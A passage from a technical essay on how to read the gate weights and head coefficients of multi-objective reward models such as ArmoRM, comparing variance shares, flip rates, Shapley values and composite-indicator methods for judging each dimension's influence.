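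The effect of the −0.109 coefficient can also be roughly estimated from the model card. Multiplying a head's output by 5 and subtracting 0.5 converts it to HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, so one grade corresponds to 0.2 in the output. The head's rating for verbosity is 1.30 on that scale, while the annotators gave 2. The 1.30 corresponds to an output of 0.359, which gives −0.039 when multiplied by the coefficient. A response one grade more verbose, with the same raw ratings otherwise, would score 0.022 less. With the multiplier β at its initial value of 100, this difference would give the less verbose of two otherwise tied responses a 90% chance of being preferred.

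The three printed numbers leave out most of the gate's weight. Code complexity and instruction following together have 0.278, so the other 17 heads share 0.722 if the weights sum to one. (The released model multiplies all 19 weights by one learned number, so the sum is close to one only if that number is.) None of the 16 unlisted heads can exceed 0.079, so if verbosity's own gate weight is small, at least ten of them are needed to make up the remainder. The gate therefore gives the prompt a fairly even mixture with one dominant head. The list of three shows little of this mixture, and it doesn't show whether any head is gated out, since an unlisted coefficient could be 0.078 or practically zero.

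The gate depends only on the prompt, so these coefficients apply to any response to the same prompt. The model card also gives scores for a polite numbered list of fifteen synonyms and a one-line refusal. The code complexity head has a coefficient of 0.199 for both, whether or not it measures the complexity of code. Explaining why one response beats another requires the difference between their ratings as well as the coefficient.

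### When a gate weight is close enough to zero

A softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of one of the gate's outputs, so no weight is exactly zero. Calling a dimension "gated out" therefore requires a threshold.

RLHFlow sets the softmax temperature to 10 in the released configuration, so the gate's outputs are divided by 10 before the exponential. If 18 heads have equal weights, the last head's output must be about 40 below theirs for its weight to be 0.001, compared with about 4 at a temperature of 1. The network can learn such a difference, but the higher temperature makes the weights more even for any given outputs. If the outputs are all close to zero when training begins, each weight starts near 1/19, or 0.053. A head may still have a weight around that value after training because the preference pairs provided no training signal to change it.

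The sharpest threshold would come from the effect on predictions. Because the ratings run from 0 to 1, two responses can normally differ by at most about 1 on any head, so a head with coefficient c can change the gap between them by at most about c. With β at 100, the largest change from an even contest is as follows:

| Effective coefficient | Winning probability after a full-scale difference |
|---|---|
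| 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 |

At this β, a coefficient of 0.001 is negligible for nearly any purpose, but one of 0.01 may not be. The example model's safety weight of 0.05 on ordinary prompts is far above any sensible cut-off, even though safety has little effect there because the responses hardly differ in safety. The cut-off has to apply to the effective coefficient, not the gate weight, or it would classify verbosity in the example model as gated out. It also has to specify β, since multiplying β by ten makes the same coefficient matter ten times as much to the predicted probability. β doesn't affect which of two responses ranks higher, and even a tiny coefficient can reverse their ranking when they are nearly tied.

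The architecture diagram in the paper by Wang and colleagues shows multipliers of 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness, 0 for coherence and complexity, and −0.2 for verbosity. These numbers illustrate a weighted sum and are no evidence that ArmoRM ignores coherence. They can't be gate weights because those are always positive, and here one is negative and two are zero. They also can't be the effective coefficients in the model's equations. There, the coefficient of every head except verbosity is its gate weight, so those coefficients can't add up to more than one, but in the diagram they add up to 1.4.

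### Models with fixed weights

A reward model can also combine its heads with the same weights for every prompt. Without a gate, the weights don't have to be non-negative, so a developer can give verbosity a negative weight instead of applying a correction. Each dimension has one coefficient, so a reader can compare them all in a single line.

The comparison still depends on the rating scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model returns five HelpSteer ratings between 0 and 4, and a user who wants one score has to choose a weight for each. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score per grade. In ArmoRM a grade is 0.2, so the same effect requires a coefficient of 0.5. The units aren't quite uniform within ArmoRM either, since a safe and an unsafe label are 1 apart, the same distance as five HelpSteer grades.

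The user can set fixed weights by judgement, fit them to preference pairs, or search for the values that do best on a benchmark. Weights set by judgement reflect what someone wanted the score to reward, while fitted weights reflect what helped predict a particular set of preferences. If the user searched for weights on a benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark is no longer an independent test.

A fixed set of weights also has to suit both common and rare prompts. Averaging the example model's gate weights over all prompts gives 0.385 for helpfulness, 0.05 for correctness, 0.4775 for coherence and 0.0875 for safety. Suppose a refusal to a hazardous prompt scores 0.8 higher on safety than an answer that complies, but 0.5 lower on corrected helpfulness, with no other differences. The refusal's overall score is then about 0.12 lower under the average weights, but 0.59 higher under the gate's weights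 for hazardous prompts.

ArmoRM's results show a much smaller effect for safety. When Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with learned fixed weights, accuracy in RewardBench's Safety category fell only from 92.2 to 90.2. Learned weights don't have to equal the average of the gate's weights, and 19 heads provide more ways to detect an unsafe response than five. Fixed weights may also be enough if many pairs in the category differ on several heads in the same direction.

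Some models combine ratings without coefficients. RLHFlow's code repository, *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* (2024), includes a reward model from January 2025 that uses a decision tree. A decision tree compares numbers with thresholds and branches according to the result, so changing a rating may have no effect until the rating crosses a threshold. The effect of a dimension also depends on the values of the others, so no single number can describe that effect.

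### The dispute over attention weights

In many language networks, an attention layer uses a softmax to give each word a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes on the weighted average of the words' vectors. Researchers have argued before about whether the words with the largest weights explain the model's prediction.

Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Working mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, they compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted, and often found weak agreement. They also found that shuffling the weights frequently had little effect on the prediction, and that they could construct very different weights that produced almost the same output. If two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it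 seems wrong to call either one its explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A network that computes its weights by one learned rule may be unable to produce those alternatives. They also tested uniform weights and found that these did about as well as learned attention on some of the datasets. The task hardly needs attention on such data, so we learn little when attention fails to explain the predictions. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked to varying degrees, but the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation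 depends on what one requires of an explanation.

The objection about alternative weights applies to ArmoRM if we look at only one response. The longer cooking answer scores 0.720 in the example model, with coherence contributing 0.450. Gate weights of 0.511 for helpfulness and 0.489 for safety, with nothing for coherence, would also give 0.720. But the two sets of weights produce different scores for other responses. If the safety rating fell by 0.10, the real score would fall by 0.005 and the alternative score by 0.049. With enough responses to one prompt, only one set of coefficients fits all the scores, provided that no head is an exact linear combination of the others. Where heads overlap heavily, quite different weights can still produce similar rankings.

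Other features of the gate make its weights easier to interpret than attention weights. Each gate weight multiplies one number with a known training target, and the score is the sum of these products. Changing a head's output therefore changes the score in exact proportion to that head's coefficient, however large the change. The weights also stay the same when the response changes. An attention weight instead multiplies a vector that usually contains information from neighbouring words, and later layers can amplify one part of the resulting average and discard another.

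The experiment with fixed weights resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention weights. ArmoRM's gate outperforms fixed weights overall, but not on Chat, where fixed weights scored 99.4 and the gate 96.9. On chat prompts, a difference between two sets of gate weights may not affect how well the model ranks responses.

A coefficient gives the exact effect of changing one head's output while the others stay fixed. A researcher can do this inside the model, but perhaps not with any actual response, because all 19 heads read the same feature vector. Rewriting a response to make it more helpful will usually change several outputs at once.

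## From coefficient to influence on the ranking

A reward model ranks two responses by the gap between their scores. When the gate reads only the prompt, the effective coefficients are the same for both responses, so the gap is

R(x, A) − R(x, B) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) × (zᵢ(x, A) − zᵢ(x, B))

Each head contributes its coefficient times its head gap, the difference between its raw outputs for the two responses. A head with equal outputs, like coherence in the cooking example, contributes nothing, however large its coefficient.

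The formula fails if the gate also takes the response as input. Two answers that both have a coherence rating of 0.90 could then have coherence weights of 0.50 and 0.40, and coherence would add 0.09 to the gap despite the equal ratings.

### How much a head varies

Over many pairs, the typical size of a head's contribution depends on how much its output varies between responses to the same prompt. A simple measure of influence is therefore the absolute value of the coefficient times the standard deviation within a prompt. For ordinary prompts in the example model, the products are:

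| Dimension | Effective coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Verbosity | −0.225 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| Correctness | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Safety | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Coherence has the largest gate weight but only an eighth of helpfulness's influence on the ranking. Correctness has the same influence as coherence, with a tenth of the gate weight. Verbosity has the second-largest influence, even though its gate weight is zero.

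The weight on coherence halves the other heads' contributions to every gap, which brings the predicted winning probabilities closer to 0.5 but hardly changes the ranking. A weight on a verbosity head that the correction cancels has the same side effect. A large weight on a nearly constant head can therefore mean that the preferences on those prompts were hard to predict, not that the head helped to predict them.

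ArmoRM's model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the top coefficients without accounting for how much each dimension's output varies between answers. For the prompt about synonyms, code complexity's coefficient is about 2.5 times that of instruction following. Instruction following still has more influence on the ranking than code complexity if its output varies more than 2.5 times as much between answers to that prompt.

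Whether a product of 0.010 is small depends on the usual gap between scores. If the outputs are normally distributed, two answers to an ordinary prompt in the example model differ by 0.08 on average. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, depending on which quality the pairs tested, and 4 to 10 for a single-score Skywork model. A contribution of 0.01 would be half of ArmoRM's smallest average gap but negligible in the Skywork model.

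### Swing weights

Decision analysts reached the same conclusion about weights decades ago. They often compare options, such as vehicle designs, by rating each one on several attributes and taking a weighted average of the ratings, which has the same form as ArmoRM's score. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) distinguish two ways to choose the weights. Importance weights reflect how much someone prefers one attribute to another, which they consider too poorly defined to have a mathematical meaning. Swing weights, which they trace to Keeney and Raiffa (1976), start with every attribute at its worst level and reflect how much moving each one to its best level is worth compared with moving the others. If the range of an attribute shrinks, so does its swing weight.

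Parnell and Trainor found that students who said they understood this went back to judging importance alone when they set weights themselves. Their remedy is a grid with importance along one side and range of variation along the other. An attribute that is high on both must get the largest weight. But an attribute with high importance and low variation may get more or less weight than one with medium importance and high variation. Coherence on ordinary prompts is roughly an attribute of the first kind, with high importance and low variation. Analysts used the grid in the US Army's 2005 study of base closures to compare about 100 installations with a single model.

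In a reward model, the options are the competing responses. Suppose a best-of-four procedure has four answers with coherence ratings between 0.90 and 0.93 and helpfulness ratings between 0.45 and 0.80. With a coefficient of 0.50, moving from the lowest to the highest coherence rating adds 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015 to the score. The same move for helpfulness, with a coefficient of 0.40, adds 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation instead of the range makes the result less dependent on a single extreme answer.

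People who choose weights by judgement tend to adjust them too little for the range of each attribute. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, participants changed their weights less than the theory requires when an attribute's range changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that weights stated directly as importance did not respond to the range at all. A developer who picks fixed weights for a model with several ratings by thinking only about how much each attribute matters is likely to make the same mistake.

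### Shares of the score's variance

Coefficient times standard deviation treats each head separately, although heads often rise and fall together. Covariances take this into account. The variance of the score is its covariance with itself, and since the score is a sum, the variance splits into one term per head:

Var(R) = Σᵢ cᵢ × Cov(zᵢ, R)

Dividing each term by Var(R) gives covariance shares that add up to 100%. The covariance of two outputs is their correlation times both standard deviations, so for helpfulness in the example model

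Cov(helpfulness, R) = 0.40 × 0.0400 + 0.05 × 0.0360 − 0.225 × 0.03125 = 0.01077

Multiplied by the coefficient of 0.40, this gives 0.00431. The same steps for the other heads bring the total variance to 0.00488, so helpfulness has a share of 88%. Correctness has 10%, coherence 2% and safety about 0.02%. The share of verbosity is exactly zero, because its covariance with the score is

0.40 × 0.03125 + 0.05 × 0.03125 − 0.225 × 0.0625 = 0

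The correction produces this result by design, since its purpose is to remove the correlation with verbosity.

Correctness has five times the share of coherence, although their products are equal. The correctness output usually rises and falls with helpfulness, so its small contribution tends to push the score further in the direction it is already moving. Coherence varies independently of the other heads, so its contributions offset theirs as often as they reinforce them.

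These figures depend on which responses the researcher collects. Suppose the responses came from a weaker language model that sometimes rambles, and the standard deviation of the coherence output rose from 0.02 to 0.15. Coherence's covariance share would rise from 2% to 54%, even with the same reward model.

The variance also has to be measured within prompts. Suppose coherence ratings average 0.95 on half of the ordinary prompts and 0.65 on the other half, still with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each prompt. The standard deviation pooled over all prompts is then 0.15, and multiplying it by the coefficient gives 0.076, nearly as much as for helpfulness. But most of that variation is between answers to different prompts, which the reward model never has to rank against each other.

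### Verbosity has no share and still decides rankings

A covariance share of zero does not mean that a dimension is unused. Take two answers to an ordinary prompt. Answer A exceeds answer B by 0.08 on helpfulness, 0.10 on correctness and 0.45 on verbosity, and they are equal on coherence and safety. The gap is

0.40 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.10 − 0.225 × 0.45 = 0.032 + 0.005 − 0.101 = −0.064

so B wins by 0.064. Without the verbosity term, A would win by 0.037. In the example model, an answer that is 0.45 more verbose is on average 0.225 better on both helpfulness and correctness. A gains much less than that from its extra length, and the verbosity term penalises it accordingly. For an answer with the average gain the penalty would only cancel the benefit, which is why the covariance is zero.

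The flip rate measures such effects directly. It is the share of response pairs whose order changes when a dimension is removed, that is, when a researcher replaces the head's raw output with the same constant for both responses. In a real model, the researcher would score a set of pairs twice and count the reversals. For the example model there is a formula, provided that the outputs are normally distributed and the two responses are independent draws. If ρ is the correlation, within a prompt, between the scores before and after the removal, then

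flip rate = arccos(ρ) / π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 1 gives no flips, and a correlation of 0 gives 50%, as for two unrelated rankings. Removing helpfulness flips 45% of pairs, so the remaining terms rank answers almost independently of the original score. Removing verbosity flips 22%. The rates for coherence, correctness and safety are 5%, 4% and 0.5%.

Coherence still flips one pair in twenty because some pairs are nearly tied. The coherence term rarely differs by more than 0.03 between two answers, so it can reverse only small leads. A flip rate counts these reversals the same as reversals of large leads, which is a reason to report the size of the affected gaps too.

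The result also depends on what the researcher removes. If the researcher holds the raw helpfulness output constant, the correction still subtracts 0.20 × verbosity from it. Setting helpfulness's gate weight to zero, without rescaling the other weights, removes that penalty too, and the flip rate is then 28% instead of 45%.

A high flip rate doesn't imply that the dimension makes the ranking better. If removing verbosity flips 22% of pairs, accuracy over all pairs could rise or fall by up to 22 percentage points, or stay the same if half of the reversals correct a mistake and half introduce one. Benchmark accuracy with and without a dimension can therefore be the same even when the dimension changes many individual rankings.

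### Composite indicators

A composite indicator combines several measurements into one number, usually to rank countries or institutions. The United Nations publishes the weights for one such indicator, the Human Development Index, and readers take them to show how much each measurement counts.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show how this can be wrong with the example of a dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one third. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1 and all three are uncorrelated, the index has a squared correlation of 0.78 with publications and 0.016 with each of the others. By this measure, publications matter 49 times as much as teaching. Suppose she then rescales all three to equal variance, but teaching and administration correlate at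 0.7. The squared correlations become 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so teaching now counts for nearly three times as much as publications.

Developers of composite indicators commonly rescale measurements to run from 0 to 1, which gives them the same range but does not make their variances equal. Wang and colleagues rescaled ArmoRM's training ratings in the same way, so there is no reason to expect its 19 outputs to have similar variances.

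Paruolo and colleagues point out that weights give a rate of exchange between dimensions. In the example model, a rise of 0.08 in coherence makes up for a fall of 0.10 in helpfulness, since each changes the score by 0.04. That rate is exact, but few pairs of answers differ by 0.08 in coherence, because that is four standard deviations.

#### Equalising the spreads

The dean could have avoided her first problem by standardising each measurement (dividing it by its standard deviation) before weighting it. Researchers who train language models on several rewards at once disagree about whether to do something similar. They build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) notes that the rewards with the largest variance affect this comparison most, and normalises each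 reward separately. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the training signal, 1/√K. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises first and applies the developer's weights afterwards. *DVAO* (2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot within the group of responses, on the grounds that variation in the others is mostly noise.

If the example model's outputs were standardised and its gate weights stayed the same, a change of one standard deviation would move the score by 0.50 for coherence and 0.40 for helpfulness. Coherence would then have the largest influence on ordinary prompts, based on rating differences of about 0.02, a tenth of a grade on HelpSteer's scale. Standardising gives coherence the importance that its weight suggests if the head can measure such small differences reliably, but otherwise the ranking would depend heavily on prediction error.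 For this reason, it is often right for a head that barely varies to have little influence.

#### The main effect

Paruolo and colleagues trace covariance shares to psychologists of the late 1960s, who called them effective weights, and object that they can be negative. This would happen in the example model on prompts where helpfulness and correctness correlate with verbosity at 0.8 instead of 0.625, because the correction would then be too small. Verbosity's share would be −29% and helpfulness's 113%, and neither makes sense as a portion of the variance.

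They prefer a measure that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio, which they call the main effect:

Sᵢ = Var(E(R | zᵢ)) / Var(R)

Here E(R | zᵢ) is the average score of responses with a given output on head i. The main effect is the proportion, from 0 to 1, by which the score's variance would fall on average if that output were held fixed. When the average score is linear in the output, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the output and the score. Otherwise it can be larger. If a reward model gave low scores to both very short and very long answers, verbosity could have no correlation with the score but a substantial main effect.

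When Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indicators, the weights seldom matched the main effects. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 1/9 and life expectancy 1/3, yet holding either fixed would have reduced the variance of the index by about 80%. Its four measurements correlate so strongly that changing the weights makes little difference. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the teacher-to-student ratio had a weight of 20%, but its main effect was only 9% of the total for all six measurements. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding the first fixed would have reduced the variance by about 65%, and holding the second fixed by about 10%. This difference arises mainly because some parts of the index correlate negatively with others.

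For reward models, the main effect has its own drawback, since it measures how strongly a dimension is associated with the score, not whether the dimension is used. In the example model, correctness has a main effect of 45% but a coefficient of only 0.05. Most of that effect would remain if the coefficient were zero, because the correctness output would still rise and fall with helpfulness. A covariance share, by contrast, is zero whenever the coefficient is zero.

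#### Separating a head's own effect

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, deal with this by splitting the main effect into two parts. They regress one measurement on all the others and keep the residual, the portion that the others can't predict. The uncorrelated part is how much of the index's variance this residual explains. Subtracting it from the main effect leaves the correlated part, which can be negative.

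In a reward model with fixed coefficients, the uncorrelated part is cᵢ² times the variance of the residual, divided by the variance of the score. It is above zero whenever the head has a nonzero coefficient and some variation of its own. For ordinary prompts in the example model, assuming normally distributed outputs, the measures compare as follows:

| Dimension | Covariance share | Flip rate | Main effect | Uncorrelated part | Correlated part |
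|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 88% | 45% | 59% | 24% | 35% |
| Correctness | 10% | 4% | 45% | 0.4% | 45% |
| Coherence | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Safety | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Verbosity | 0% | 22% | 0% | 38% | −38% |

Verbosity's main effect is zero because its correlated and uncorrelated parts are both large and cancel. Its uncorrelated part is the largest among the five heads, which is consistent with the many pairs verbosity flips. Nearly all of correctness's main effect comes from its correlation with other heads.

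Becker and colleagues regard a negative correlated part as a sign of a conceptual problem. They found one in the Good Country Index, which gives seven components equal weight. "International peace and security" correlates negatively with the other six, and its main effect was under 2% of the total, compared with 23.5% for culture. When they adjusted the weights to make the components' influence more equal, Sudan rose 86 places out of 125 and South Africa fell 67. In a reward model with a verbosity correction, a negative correlated part does not indicate such a problem, because the correction exists to offset a correlation.

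Becker and colleagues' attempts to choose better weights are also relevant to reward models. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining, is supposed to count reporting practices twice as much as each of its three other components. But the main effect of reporting practices was 30% of the total, only slightly above the 28% for the next component. An optimiser could reach the intended proportions only by making one weight negative. When the researchers required weights of zero or more, the optimiser gave almost all the weight to reporting practices, yet the main effects of the other three components still made up more than 60% of the total.

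A softmax gate has the same restriction. If a score consisted only of the example model's helpfulness and correctness outputs, with non-negative weights, the main effect of helpfulness could be at most 1.23 times (1/0.81) that of correctness, a limit it would reach when correctness had zero weight.

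## Dimensions that overlap with one another

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two heads with identical outputs, each with a weight of 0.5. Deleting either head halves every score gap but changes no ranking, so a test that deletes one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Yet deleting both leaves the model unable to rank anything. Helpfulness and correctness in the example model overlap enough to show the same effect. On ordinary prompts, setting the gate weight for correctness to zero reverses the order of 2% of response pairs, and doing the same for helpfulness reverses 28%. Setting both to zero reverses 45%, well over the 30% total of the two separate effects.

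Training can't determine how to divide the weight between two identical heads, because a split of 1 and 0 gives every response the same score as a split of 0.5 and 0.5. A gate weight near zero may therefore mean only that a near-copy got the weight instead.

Deleting one of two identical heads can change rankings if the score includes other heads. If each copy has a weight of 0.3 and an unrelated head that varies equally has a weight of 0.4, deleting one copy reverses the ranking of about 11% of pairs. This happens because the deletion halves the weight of the shared signal relative to the unrelated head. A gate retrained without the deleted head could undo this by giving the remaining copy a weight of 0.6.

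### Dividing the credit

Statisticians face the same problem when correlated variables predict an outcome. They usually measure how well a regression fits by R², the share of the outcome's variance that it explains. Here the outcome is the score and the predictors are the heads. With two identical heads, R² is 1 for a regression on either head or both, and 0 for one on neither.

Leave-one-out importance is the fall in R² when a researcher drops one head and refits the regression on the rest. It is zero for each twin. In the example model, it is 24% for helpfulness and 0.4% for correctness, matching the figures for the uncorrelated parts in the previous section.

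The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint pay-off among players. To apply it here, add the heads to the regression one at a time, record how much each raises R², and average over all possible orders. Whichever twin enters first raises R² by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For p heads, the share of head i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × (R²(S and i) − R²(S))

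where the sum runs over every set S of the other heads, and |S| is the number of heads in the set. The shares add up to the total R². *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) finds the idea already implicit in work by Lindeman and colleagues from 1980. ArmoRM's 19 heads would require 524,287 regressions. To save computation, Lipovetsky and Conklin suggested averaging over a moderate number of random orders, as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) recounts.

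Dominance analysis, which Budescu introduced in 1993, compares heads two at a time. One head completely dominates another if adding it to the regression raises R² by more than adding the other would, no matter which of the remaining heads are already included. Two identical heads always raise R² by the same amount, so neither dominates. A weaker version, general dominance, compares each head's average increase in R². *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026) notes that this average equals the Shapley value.

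On ordinary prompts in the example model, the Shapley shares are 47% for helpfulness, 27% for correctness, 24% for verbosity and 2% for coherence. Helpfulness completely dominates correctness but not verbosity. Alone, helpfulness explains 59% of the score's variance and verbosity explains none, but once correctness is in the regression, verbosity adds 29 percentage points and helpfulness adds only 15. The Shapley shares don't show this reversal because they average each dimension's contribution over all combinations of the other dimensions.

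| Measure | Each identical head | Correctness in the example model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, other weights fixed | no pairs reversed | 2% of pairs reversed | Does the current ranking change without this head? |
| Leave-one-out with refitting | 0 | 0.4% | Does this head carry information about the score that the others lack? |
| Shapley value of R² | 50% | 27% | What is this head's fair share of the credit for predicting the score? |
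| Complete dominance | neither dominates | helpfulness dominates it | Does one head always add more than another? |

None of these measures can replace the effective coefficient. If correctness had a coefficient of zero, its main effect would barely fall, and its Shapley share would fall only from 27% to 25%. Similarly, two perfectly correlated dimensions with weights of 1 and 0 each get a Shapley share of 50%. The covariance share gives them 100% and 0%. It is also a Shapley value, but its pay-off is the variance of the terms included so far, with their coefficients fixed. Anyone who reports a Shapley value therefore has to state the pay-off.

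*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) objects that Shapley values shrink as the number of identical variables grows. With 19 identical heads, each would get about 5% of the credit for a signal that determines the whole score. The paper suggests that a version of leave-one-out adjusted for correlation may be preferable. With perfect copies, that measure's confidence interval would be infinitely wide, which the paper considers appropriate because nobody can estimate the importance of one copy separately. A researcher who has the reward model can still delete correlated heads as a group, as well as one by one, to measure their combined effect.

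### An idle head and an idle attribute

Suppose the example gate moves all of helpfulness's weight to correctness on ordinary prompts. The score becomes

0.45 × (correctness − 0.5 × verbosity) + 0.50 × coherence + 0.05 × safety

The new score has a variance of 0.00504, the old score has a variance of 0.00488, and their covariance is 0.00432. Their correlation is therefore 0.00432 / √(0.00504 × 0.00488), or about 0.87, and 84% of pairs keep their order. The scores would be even more correlated without the verbosity correction, which removes variation that helpfulness and correctness share and lowers the correlation between those two dimensions from 0.9 to 0.84.

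The helpfulness head's output no longer affects the score on these prompts. Answers that it rates as more helpful still tend to score higher, because correctness now contributes most of what helpfulness used to. An answer with a helpfulness output 0.20 above average for its prompt scores 0.046 above average, compared with 0.054 before the change.

The substitution fails for responses that break the usual pattern. If two answers differ by 0.10 in helpfulness but match on every other head, their old scores differ by 0.04 and their new scores are the same.

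ArmoRM has separate helpfulness heads for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and the two could carry much of the same information. A gate weight near zero on the UltraFeedback head therefore would not show that the model ignores helpfulness. To show that an attribute is unused, a researcher has to check that the score doesn't respond to it through any head.

### Correlations in real ratings

In NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets, human annotators rated every response on the same five attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, compared how strongly four of them correlate with helpfulness in the new dataset and in the original *HelpSteer* (2023):

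| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. These correlations pool responses to different prompts and may differ among responses to the same prompt. They also depend on who or what wrote the responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute coherence's weaker correlation with helpfulness to the use of stronger language models, whose responses are nearly all coherent. They suggest that factual accuracy then matters more to how helpful a response seems.

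Some of the overlap probably comes from the annotators. They agreed with one another at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect. If the final ratings average three annotators' scores, their reliability is about 0.92, and two attributes rated with independent errors would be unlikely to correlate above that. The observed correlation of 0.94 suggests that an annotator who overrates a response's correctness tends to overrate its helpfulness too.

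Language models that rate text have a similar problem, which matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 produced its ratings. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) took texts with the same human rating on one attribute and split them in half by how far that rating was from the text's ratings on other attributes. A judge that treats attributes separately should match human ratings equally well in both halves. All ten judge models they tested matched human ratings significantly less well on at least some attributes in the half where the ratings differed more. Telling a judge to disregard the other attributes did not consistently help. Human annotators agreed with one another to a similar degree in both halves, so Li and Chaturvedi infer that humans were less affected, although annotators who share a bias would also agree.

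Good texts tend to be good in several ways, so correlated ratings alone don't prove that a judge confuses attributes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between the traits that language models rated in essays, and attributes most of this to real correlation between writing abilities. The correlation left after statistical adjustment averaged 0.26. On the two essay sets that allowed a direct comparison with two human raters, no model's leftover correlation was higher than that of the more affected human rater. Neither study examined UltraFeedback, so the share of its overlap that comes from GPT-4 is unknown.

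#### From ratings to heads

Correlations between heads can't be inferred from correlations between ratings. Verbosity is only weakly correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer's ratings, but Wang and colleagues describe most of ArmoRM's head outputs as highly correlated with verbosity. A head captures only the part of a rating that it can predict from the shared features, so two heads can be much more correlated than the ratings they were trained on.

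*reward-lens* compares directions inside two reward models for four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in a single-score Skywork model. The directions overlap considerably, but the correlation between outputs also depends on how the underlying features vary. For example, two heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet their outputs correlate at 0.8 if the two features vary independently and the first has three times the standard deviation of the second. Correlating ArmoRM's 19 outputs across many responses to the same prompt, for each of many prompts, would measure this overlap directly.

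Some developers who train language models on several rewards treat overlap as double counting. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) divides each reward's weight by one plus the sum of its absolute correlations with the others. Two identical rewards then get half weight each, so together they count as one. But because the formula uses absolute values, a correlation of −0.7 reduces a reward's weight as much as one of +0.7, even though negatively correlated rewards don't count anything twice.

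The correlations can also change during training. In an experiment with coding problems, *CorrGRPO* (2026) rewarded programs for running and for passing all tests. The share of programs that ran stayed level while the share that passed rose from about 36% to 54%, and the correlation between the two rewards rose overall. Because a program can pass only if it runs, the correlation rises when more programs pass but the same share run. If 90% of programs run, that increase in the pass rate raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.36.

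### Shared neurons with opposing effects

Two attributes can rely on the same parts of a network without being redundant. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small single-score reward models based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. Of the neurons in at least one set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons per layer.

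They then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives:

| Neurons set to zero | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The comparison favours the shared group because it is larger. If two sets of equal size overlap by 50% on this measure, the shared group is twice as large as either exclusive group. But size alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 10 points compared with 1.2.

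Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two objectives use the shared neurons in the same way by copying those neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored each task +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, so the evidence of conflict comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

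These models have no named heads, but the experiment is relevant to models that have them. Deleting a head removes one term from the score, whereas deleting a neuron can affect every head that takes it as input. If two heads weight the neuron with opposite signs, deleting it can help one attribute and harm the other.

### Information leakage in concept bottleneck models

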